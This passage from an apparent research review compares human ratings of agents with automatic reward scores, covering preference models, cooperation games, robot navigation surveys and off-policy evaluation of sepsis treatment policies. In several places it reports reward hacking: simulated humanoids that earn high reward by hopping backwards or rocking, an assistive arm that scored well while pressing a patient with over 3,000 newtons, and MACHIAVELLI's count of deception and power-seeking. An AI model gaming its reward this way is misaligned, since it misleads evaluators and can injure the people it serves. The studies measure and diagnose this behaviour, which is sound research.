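The participants learned the reward function beforehand, and Knox and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. The study therefore shows how people judge clips when they already accept the rewards, but not whether they would have chosen those rewards themselves.

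*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires raters to know, or be able to estimate, how good each action is compared with the best one, and it proposes a model between the two models. Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to find from most places on the map, and regret still predicted raters' choices better. But a street grid is much easier to judge than real driving. A passenger who does not know how quickly a car can stop may be unable to tell a necessary emergency stop from an overreaction.

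Training on people's choices can work well even if it assumes the wrong model of how people choose, and Knox and colleagues examined why in a 2023 paper. If people choose by regret, the standard method learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one, although researchers using it think it is learning rewards. An agent that maximises these estimates still behaves optimally if they are accurate. Successful training is therefore not good evidence that people judge by adding up rewards.

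The choice of model also affects experiments with simulated raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters that compare clips by regret, on the grounds that partial return does not match human judgements. These raters are probably more realistic than raters that add up the rewards in each clip.

### How the question changes the rating

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow one model or the other. They used the delivery game again and compared each group with a control group that received no such guidance. First, they displayed either the partial return or the regret of each clip next to it, without telling people to use the number. In a second experiment, they taught people to calculate the number. In a third, they taught people to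 do this in the delivery game but tested them in a different game. Finally, they changed only the question people were asked.

| Change | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed with each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
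| New question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage one group to add up rewards, they asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage another to focus on regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect. The question about decisions had an even smaller effect that could easily be chance, though nine people per group is too few to rule out a modest difference.

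Questions can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the result of each clip, including where the van ended up, but the question significantly shifted people towards judging the decisions.

Untrained people seemed to lean towards regret anyway. In the third experiment, their choices matched regret more closely than the choices of people trained in partial return matched partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think training in regret failed to carry over because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than those who had learned to add up rewards.

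For an evaluator, the display may matter more than the wording. If raters can see an agent's return while they watch, their ratings are no longer an independent check on it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, displayed the return above each clip to help its five volunteers with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The study doesn't report how often this happened, but it suggests that people notice qualities, such as smoothness, that neither model can account for if the reward function omits them.

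### What raters believe the agent can do

The regret model assumes that the agent will do as well as possible after the clip ends, but raters may expect it to do worse. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that people imagine how a clip would likely continue, so their preference can reverse if they expect the rest to go badly.

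*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes drifts. Suppose taking the short road adds 5 points and a fall subtracts 500. A rater who thinks this car would fall once in 1,000 trips expects a net gain of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points from the short road. A rater who thinks it would fall once in 20 trips expects a net loss of 20. Both can watch the same clip of the car driving safely beside the cliff and disagree about whether it took the better road, even if they agree about how bad a fall would be.

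To represent this, Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret model but replace the best possible policy with the policy the rater believes the agent will follow. An action is then good or bad relative to what that policy would achieve.

They tested the idea with videos of a simulated car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and paired clips followed the same path for the same time. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could end badly if the car made a mistake, and the other showed more cautious driving.

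After removing people who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size, the researchers had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the car crash preferred the cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious rater 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect, but it came from a single video.

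The group that saw no introductory video did not differ clearly from either of the others, so it is unclear whether the good video made people bolder, the bad one made them more careful, or both. The researchers also analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might also explain the result by making people cautious about driving in general. But people who had seen the crash also wrote more critical comments when asked which skills the car needed to learn, which counts against this explanation. GPT-4, a language model, scored these comments for safety concerns.

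The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car, and chose this wording to make people think about what the car might do in future. The effect might be smaller if the researchers asked only whether the car in the clip drove safely.

A rating of a clip is therefore partly a forecast, and people with different experiences of an agent will make different forecasts. A passenger who has ridden in the car for a year may be relaxed about a fast bend, while somebody who has just read about a crash may give the same bend a 1. Neither has misunderstood the clip, and if the car does crash occasionally, the nervous rater's score may be more accurate.

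Evaluators can reduce this variation by first showing all raters the same sample of the agent's behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues recommend unfiltered, representative runs, because hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the raters. If failures are rare, raters also need to know the failure rate, since a few clips will probably show none.

### Partners who share the rewards

Someone who works with an agent has another reason to look beyond its score, because the agent may be pursuing its own interests at their expense. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this with Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player is tempted to take every coin, but their combined score is highest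 if each takes only coins of their own colour.

McKee and colleagues trained agents to maximise

U = own reward × cos θ + partner's reward × sin θ

At θ = 0° the agent counts only its own reward, and at 45° it weights its own and its partner's rewards equally. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. After each one-minute game, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner seemed. The first two ratings formed a warmth score and the other two a competence score.

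The study had three parts. The first used the rules above, and people said which of two agents they preferred. The second added 2 points to every outcome, so nobody could lose points. In the third part, people played once with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. The researchers estimated how strongly each factor predicted these preferences while holding the others constant:

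| Odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation | First part (101 people) | Second part (99 people) | Third part (301 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's perceived warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Person's own score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Partner's perceived competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | No clear effect |

In the first part, a typical advantage in warmth would raise the chance that a person prefers an agent from 50 per cent to about 75 per cent. A similar advantage in the person's own score would raise it to 68 per cent, while one in competence would lower it to 46 per cent. Score affected preferences in every part, but warmth had a larger effect.

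The comparison may slightly understate how much people care about score, because the game displayed only the last three coins collected and no running total. People had to guess which partner had earned them more, and they might have paid more attention to their score if they could have seen it.

The warmth ratings also reflected a correct judgement about whose interests each agent was serving. The generous agents had learned to leave their partner's coins alone, and people rated them as much warmer than the selfish agents. A selfish agent's own reward function gives no weight to its partner's interests, just as a car's return may leave out the harm it does to other people.

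McKee and colleagues had not expected competence to count against an agent. A plausible reason is that a skilled selfish player takes more of a participant's coins. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, and one participant reported feeling "anger and hatred" towards a partner. Losing coins probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because competence still counted against an agent after the researchers accounted for score.

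The steady selfish agent comes close to being an example of an agent with the highest return and the lowest rating. In training, selfish agents collected more coins than generous ones, and random actions reduced the number collected, yet people ranked the steady selfish agent last. However, coins collected are only part of the return, because a partner can also take points away.

### Partners who want the same thing

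In the card game Hanabi, the whole team gets one score, from 0 to 25, so selfishness cannot explain bad ratings. Players see each other's cards but not their own. They have to play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints, so each player must work out what a teammate means by a hint.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and one that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference in the teams' scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

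That result was about one learned agent, and later agents did better. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two agents from a set of eight. Participants then rated their partner on things like trust, predictability and whether it understood their intentions. The researchers combined six of the answers into a teamwork rating.

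Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. One of them also had the highest average score when playing with a copy of itself, at 24.2 out of 25, so a learned agent can be both skilled and popular with its human partners. These agents start from a way of playing that relies only on information in the game, not on private conventions between partners, which may make them easier for a stranger to follow.

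Across all the agents, the score a person and an agent achieved together had a correlation of only 0.35 with the teamwork rating. Without an agent that played at random, which almost everyone could recognise as bad, the correlation was 0.20, meaning that differences in score account for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. However, this calculation uses individual ratings, and people can disagree about the same agent for many reasons, so the agents' average ratings could follow their average scores more closely.

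Obvious mistakes seem to explain some of the bad ratings. Siu and colleagues gave players a button to press whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43 per cent of the presses after the agent played a card, it already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. In 13 per cent of the presses after a discard, it had enough information to determine that the discarded card was playable.

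The researchers estimate that each extra percentage point of such discards goes with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating. This estimate needs caution because it extends well beyond the behaviour they observed. Apart from the random agent, no agent threw away playable cards more than about 0.5 per cent of the time in games with other agents. An excellent move can also look foolish. Siu and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake until it helped win the game.

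A single question about preference cannot separate these reasons for liking or disliking a partner. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed more detailed questionnaires and tested them with 409 people. One draws on eight qualities of a good partner, including reliability, knowing its own limits, making its intentions clear and responding to direction. The questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones in a card game, with a decision-support system and in conversations with a language model. They measure how people experience the cooperation, so an evaluator would still need to measure the task's outcome separately.

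### Games without physical risk

Nobody could get hurt in Coins or Hanabi, and the worst a bad partner could do was reduce the participants' pay. This matters most for the findings about competence. In Coins, people could like a generous partner that moved at random half the time because its mistakes did little harm. They would presumably feel differently if it were performing surgery, however cooperative it was.

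It is also reasonable to guess that predictability matters more around a robot arm, where a surprising movement can break a bone rather than lose a point, but neither game can test this. The participants themselves gained or lost from the agent's behaviour, whereas a pedestrian has no share in a car's reward and cannot choose a different car. A game of Coins lasts a minute and has no disasters, so it cannot show whether people would keep trusting a pleasant partner that was very occasionally dangerous.

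## How closely do ratings and automatic scores agree for robots and simulated agents?

For real agents, human ratings and return usually put some pairs of trajectories in the same order and other pairs in opposite orders, so measuring agreement means counting both kinds of pair. Ratings rarely reverse the order by return completely, as they did for the three invented drivers, Fast, Middle and Careful.

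### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to do the counting. A person compares some trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is then

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order whether ranked by the person or by return, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only on return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic that ranges from −1 to 1.

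Suppose a rater ranks five drives, which makes ten pairs. The return agrees with the rater on seven pairs, disagrees on two and ties on one, so P = 7, Q = 2, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0:

σ = 5 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.53

Counting the tie as a disagreement would give 0.4, and counting it as an agreement would give 0.6. For Fast, Middle and Careful, the return reverses all three pairs, so P = 0, Q = 3 and σ = −3/3 = −1.

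The coefficient can also compare policies whose results vary from run to run. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of four policies for a car. The first completes the trip safely and has a return of 10, the second stays parked and has 0, and the third crashes and has −50. The fourth completes the trip nine times in ten and crashes otherwise, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would probably prefer the parked car. Return puts the other five pairs in the right order, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

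That looks like fairly good agreement, but the one pair that the two measures rank in opposite order is a car that crashes on every tenth trip and a car that stays at home. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so where safety matters, an evaluator needs to know which pairs are reversed as well as how many.

Since only the order counts, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the coefficient unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues proved that some of the hints that designers add to speed up learning also leave it unchanged. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an endless run, whatever one step adds, the next step takes away, until only the first term is left:

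G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Trajectories that start in the same situation s₀ all lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. If one clip starts on a motorway and another in a car park, the hints can change their order. A plain bonus for overtaking doesn't cancel out like this, so it can change the order even when both clips start in the same place.

### Designers who can see the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small grid game in which an agent must find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they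 also saw each function's coefficient.

The "expert" was a program that ranked trajectories by how long the agent went without hunger, so the study can't show how well the coefficient reflects a person's judgement. It is good evidence that specialists misjudge what a reward function will favour, even in a game with 16 squares.

A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's preferences. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights in a reward function to match these preferences. All of them could see the return of each clip they reviewed, and six could also see the coefficient.

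Agents trained on the reward functions from these six people landed on the pad in 63 per cent of test runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five people (p = 0.042). With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Even the designers with the coefficient did much worse than the game's own reward function, which produced agents that landed on the pad every time. Their work was also slow, and they changed the weights 44 times on average.

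In the grid game, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) needed far more data for a harder task in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They had a language model write reward functions for a realistic racing game and wanted to discard the bad ones before training agents for days, so they checked whether the coefficient, calculated from existing clips, predicted which reward function would produce the preferred driver after training. It needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance. The system had collected only ten in each of its four rounds, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the coefficient had probably not helped much.

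One likely reason is that training can lead an agent to loopholes that none of the existing clips show. The preferences in this test also came from a model that interprets video and text, not from people. It agreed with human experts on 74 per cent of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 79 per cent.

### Ratings of 257 clips

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares ratings and automatic scores most directly. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function, a program trains an agent on it, and the language model revises the function based on the results. The researchers wanted to know whether agents with high scores were doing what the designers intended.

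Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from 22 simulated tasks without knowing which method had produced each agent. They graded completion, or how fully the agent did the task, on a five-point scale. For most clips they also graded naturalness, or how closely the agent's way of doing the task matched what they expected. The table compares each clip's completion rating with its automatic score, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

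| Tasks | Clips | Average automatic score | Average rating | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple bodies run, swim, balance or reach | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: a robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a human-shaped robot walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
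| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Rank agreement here means Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings instead of counting pairs. It is often higher than the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For the four driving records above, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and the coefficient is 0.67.

Across all the clips, the average automatic score and the average human rating are almost identical, but only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Ratings are much higher than automatic scores for the assistive arm and much lower for the humanoid.

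Careless rating probably doesn't explain the low figures. The two raters' completion ratings had a rank agreement of 0.83 on the 24 clips they both rated. They gave the same grade only 42 per cent of the time, so they mostly agreed on the order of the clips but used the scale differently. However, both knew the tasks well, so other people might rate the clips differently.

Human ratings of the assistive arm were too high because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient's skin. The automatic score is the share of steps in which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition. Raters saw the robot reach the patient and hold a believable pose, and they gave credit for what seemed to be happening. On video, a sponge held just above the patient's arm looks much the same as one that is washing it.

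The same camera can also hide an injury. One robot arm trained to scratch an itch scored well on the task's reward function, although at one point it pressed on the patient with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored low on a separate Assistax measure meant to reflect the patient's preferences. An evaluator who saw only the video and the task reward could easily have approved this arm.

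For the humanoid, the disagreement came from a flaw in the automatic score, which rewards an upright posture and forward speed when the task is walking. Nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple programs, one that makes the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that makes it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained agents. These robots clearly aren't walking, and the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness grade in 70 of 73 cases.

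The agreement of 0.26 is low partly because of this unanimity. If nearly every clip gets the lowest rating, there are few differences for the automatic score to match, so the rank correlation can be low even when raters are consistent and right.

Naturalness was harder to judge on the other tasks. The two raters' agreement on naturalness was 0.54 across all the clips they both rated, and the agreement between naturalness ratings and the automatic score was 0.47. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (about one in seven) had very low naturalness ratings.

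The study also used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to rate the clips. When agents performed badly, its ratings were about as close to the automatic score as people's were. For high-scoring agents, its average error was about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for people. It would therefore be least useful for choosing between agents that all do fairly well.

### Similar returns, different ratings

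Kharyal and colleagues ran a smaller study with people from outside the research team. Eight participants rated clips from one or both of two simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target and holds it there. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The participants chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. A simulated rater would do this only when the two returns fell on either side of a boundary between grades. Some of the variation must be inconsistency, but some could be a response to differences that barely affect the return. For example, the researchers had told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and two arms can move very differently but finish with similar returns.

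Kharyal and colleagues' training results indirectly suggest that human ratings agree with return, though the paper doesn't report a rank agreement between the two. Agents trained on people's ratings earned only slightly less than agents trained on simulated ratings, which followed the return exactly, so the human ratings must have contained much of the same information.

The ratings were still less effective than the task's own rewards for training agents. When Muslimani and colleagues used the same ratings in their 2026 study, their best method trained Hopper agents with an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the task's rewards. Each person had rated only about a hundred clips, so too little data may explain more of the gap than any disagreement about what good hopping looks like. The instructions may have raised agreement by ranking typical behaviours from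 worst to best.

### Robots moving among people

A robot that carries supplies down a hospital corridor has to reach its destination without startling or blocking people who don't benefit from its arrival. Surveying those people is slow and expensive, so developers would like to find measurements that can replace a survey, or to collect ratings once and reuse them, as some driving benchmarks do.

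In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared 11 such measurements with survey answers from 70 people. A wheeled robot made 24 runs through a laboratory while people walked past it, crossed its path or deliberately got in its way. The survey participants watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated people's movements. No question used the word "comfort", but unobtrusiveness and friendliness come close to it.

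Measures of distance were most closely related to these answers. They included the robot's average distance from the nearest person and the share of time it spent in a person's intimate space, usually defined as within 45 centimetres. Both were related to ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and anticipation. The time the robot took to reach its goal was also related to the ratings, while its average speed was related only to ratings of anticipation.

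Other measurements did worse. The length of the robot's path was of little use, and so was "social work", which uses a model of how pedestrians repel one another to estimate how much the robot disturbs them. Of the 11 measurements, only the time to reach the goal was clearly related to smoothness. The total amount of turning wasn't, though the researchers had expected it to be.

Trepella and colleagues also sorted the runs into two groups, once by the survey answers and once by the measurements. They measured how well the two groupings matched, using an index that is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for a chance match. Using all 11 measurements gave −0.04. The best subset (speed, social work per second, distance from people, and time in the two closest zones) gave 0.54. But they found this subset by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on 24 runs, and the best of so many will score well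 partly by luck. It needs to be tested on new runs before anyone relies on it.

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer testbed in which thirty people took turns walking around a real robot, instead of watching dots on a screen, and then rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and anticipation. The researchers tested each of eight controllers, the programs that choose the robot's movements, five times in each of eight situations, for 320 runs in total.

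The table shows the results for a narrow turn, where the robot meets a person coming round a corner. DWA and MPPI are two common planning methods. Each also ran with an added penalty for coming close to people, or with one based on the pedestrian model. ORCA and SFM are models of crowd movement that steer the robot directly.

| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Average distance from nearest person | Average rating out of 5 |
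|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 3.85 |
| MPPI with pedestrian model | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.80 |
| SFM | 4 of 5 | 0.45 m | 3.45 |
| MPPI with closeness cost | 3 of 5 | 0.47 m | 3.33 |
| DWA with closeness cost | 5 of 5 | 0.50 m | 3.05 |
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 2.70 |
| ORCA | 1 of 5 | 0.60 m | 2.44 |
| DWA with pedestrian model | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 2.38 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between success and ratings in this table is 0.28. The controller with the highest rating failed in two of its five runs, while plain DWA always reached the goal but was rated sixth. Between distance and ratings, the coefficient is −0.25, although distance was one of the best measures in the earlier survey. The controller that kept furthest from people usually failed because it stopped in the middle of the turn just as the person appeared. People gave it 3.62 for safety but 1.00, the lowest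 possible grade, for naturalness.

In an ordinary corridor, success rates were even less informative. Six of the eight controllers reached the goal every time, so the success rate couldn't separate them, but people's average ratings of their behavior ranged from 1.75 to 3.85.

Each controller had five runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance, and Trepella and colleagues describe most of them as tendencies. None of the controllers was trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had wanted to include some that were, but most of those trained to take people into account worked poorly outside simulation. One popular model could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the other controllers made 20 a second. The testbed is a good example of how researchers now report ratings and measurements side by side, but it can't show how people would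 rate a learned policy in the same corridor.

### Points and harms in text games

In all these studies, the automatic score measures how well the agent did its task. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that compares the points an agent earns with the harm it does to other characters. In its 134 text adventure games, the agent reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The agent earns points for achievements in the story, and the benchmark separately counts harmful behaviour such as deception and seeking power.

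The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to label the scenes because there were over half a million, too many for people to label by hand. They found its labels more accurate than those of human annotators. They then found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, although they could steer agents towards less harmful choices and the agents still played competently.

MACHIAVELLI therefore compares two automatic scores. Nobody rated an agent after watching it play a whole game, and the harm count works like a safety cost that uses a language model's labels to identify harmful events. A person might forgive a lie that saves a character's life, or judge one betrayal to be worse than ten small thefts. A harm count can reflect such judgements only if somebody builds them into the weights.

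### Where agreement is high

Ratings and scores agreed best when a robot arm opened drawers and pressed buttons. In these tasks, the result is visible on camera, the arm has one goal, and no one else is affected. The other tasks each lack at least one of these conditions. It is hard to judge a running body's speed from a clip, or to see contact from across a room. A humanoid has to walk properly as well as move forward, but its score covers little more than posture and speed. People near a robot in a corridor care how it passes them, whether or not it reaches its destination.

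These conditions are only a plausible explanation, because the tasks also differ in many other ways. Researchers could test one of the conditions by showing raters the assistive arm's clips again with the contact force displayed on screen. If hidden contact is the main problem, rank agreement should rise well above 0.36.

Until someone runs such tests, the 0.78 for drawers and buttons is a poor guide to driving or surgery. Those tasks have several aims, some of their most important events are hard to see, and the people at risk may have no say in how the agent is scored.

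## Why do clinicians reject treatment policies with high estimated returns?

Researchers can measure a robot's return by running it, but they can't try an untested treatment policy on critically ill patients, because a bad policy could kill them. Instead, they estimate the policy's return from records of patients whose doctors chose the treatments themselves. This estimate can be badly wrong, so a clinician may be right to reject a policy with a high estimated return even if return is a good measure of a policy's quality.

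Most of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the best doses. The best-known learned policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressor. Each dose has five levels, which makes 25 possible treatments. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

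### Estimating a return from doctors' decisions

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the return of a policy from records of what others did. The usual method is importance weighting, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain using sepsis. Each decision in a patient's record gets a ratio:

probability that the new policy would choose this treatment / probability that doctors would choose it

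Multiplying the ratios for all of a patient's decisions gives the patient's weight, w. If R is the patient's return and N is the number of patients, then

estimated return = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Suppose 1,000 patients look equally ill in the records, and doctors make two decisions about each. Each time, they give a vasopressor with probability 0.9 and withhold it with probability 0.1. In total, 700 patients survive, so the doctors' average return is 40. A new policy would always withhold the drug. Any record that includes a dose gets a weight of 0, because the new policy would never have given it. A record with no doses gets a weight of (1/0.1) × (1/0.1) = 100, and about ten patients have one. If nine of them survive, then

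estimated return = 100 × (9 × 100 − 1 × 100) / 1,000 = 80

The doctors probably withheld the drug from these ten patients because they could see that the patients were less ill than the recorded numbers suggested, which could explain why withholding it seems to double the return. The estimate is also very fragile, since one more death among the ten would lower it to 60.

Fewer patient records match a new policy as the number of decisions grows. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay involved 13 decisions. If doctors choose the new policy's treatment half the time, only one stay of that length in 8,192 will match it throughout. They set aside 3,855 patients to evaluate a learned policy, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, with an average of 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 in the full data. Even a policy that always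 chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

With one version of importance weighting, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform the doctors and the learned policy. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those who had needed neither treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies learned from patient records tended to recommend minimal treatment for very ill patients. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. The records also contain almost no very ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm has little evidence of how badly leaving them untreated would go.

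Other ways of checking a policy can also mislead. One is to run the policy on a model of how patients respond to treatment. About 21 per cent of the patients in the study died, which gives the doctors a return of about 30 with a discount factor of 0.95. If nobody had died, it would have been about 51. The learned policy's return in the model was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays roughly half as long. Another way is to check whether patients were more likely to survive when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. They were, but the same was true of a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy recommends.

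*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows that a policy's estimated survival rate can depend heavily on assumptions about treatments that are rare in the records. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator based on Boston records that estimates a treatment's effect only if doctors gave it more than 20 times in the same state, which is true of 2,238 of 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. By default, the simulator gives rare treatments the average effect of the common ones, and choosing treatments at random then saves 78.0 per cent of patients, compared with 78.2 per cent for the doctors. If rare treatments are instead set to be fatal, random treatment saves 0.8 per cent and the doctors save 41.6 per cent.

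The second assumption is deliberately extreme, but it gives a lower limit that holds whatever effects the rare treatments have. Alif and colleagues then compared pairs of policies in which at least one policy used rare treatments. Without assuming anything about those treatments, they could tell which policy was better in only 6.6 per cent of pairs.

### Following simulated patients

An expert can find problems that don't show up in an estimated return. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), a team of one physician and three computer scientists, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They looked for patients for whom it recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then used the model to simulate, step by step, what would happen to these patients, and compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

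One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both at higher doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs. In the training records, 161 patients in her state had received the most common treatment, very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of them survived. Only six had received the policy's treatment, and all six survived. The algorithm did not account for this group's small size, so it treated 100 per cent survival as better than 92 per cent. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time.

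Other cases resembled hers. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely given the recommended treatment. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 and a large dose in 49. This policy apparently recommended too much treatment, whereas those described by Gottesman and colleagues recommended too little. All of them relied on treatments supported by few records.

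The simulations also included discharges that doctors would not expect. In two of the five simulations for the bypass patient, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. Among simulated patients who survived, 52.8 per cent were still on vasopressors at discharge, compared with 4.9 per cent in the training records. This may be partly because the original researchers cut off long stays after 20 four-hour periods and recorded the final outcome as if it came immediately afterwards. The model could therefore learn that a patient on high doses might be discharged at any moment.

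A second patient had lung cancer, which was missing from the model's description of his state. All five simulations predicted that he would survive for 90 days. But he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died.

Decisions to stop treatment can make doctors appear to undertreat patients compared with a learned policy. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, found that their agents consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, while doctors gave them only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that the reward depended on survival and did not account for families' decisions to stop treatment. A doctor who rejected the agents' advice might be respecting a patient's wishes,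 which the return does not measure.

Ji and colleagues chose patients for whom the model's behaviour looked suspicious. These cases are strong evidence of flaws in the model, but they can't show how often its advice would have harmed someone.

### Counting dangerous decisions

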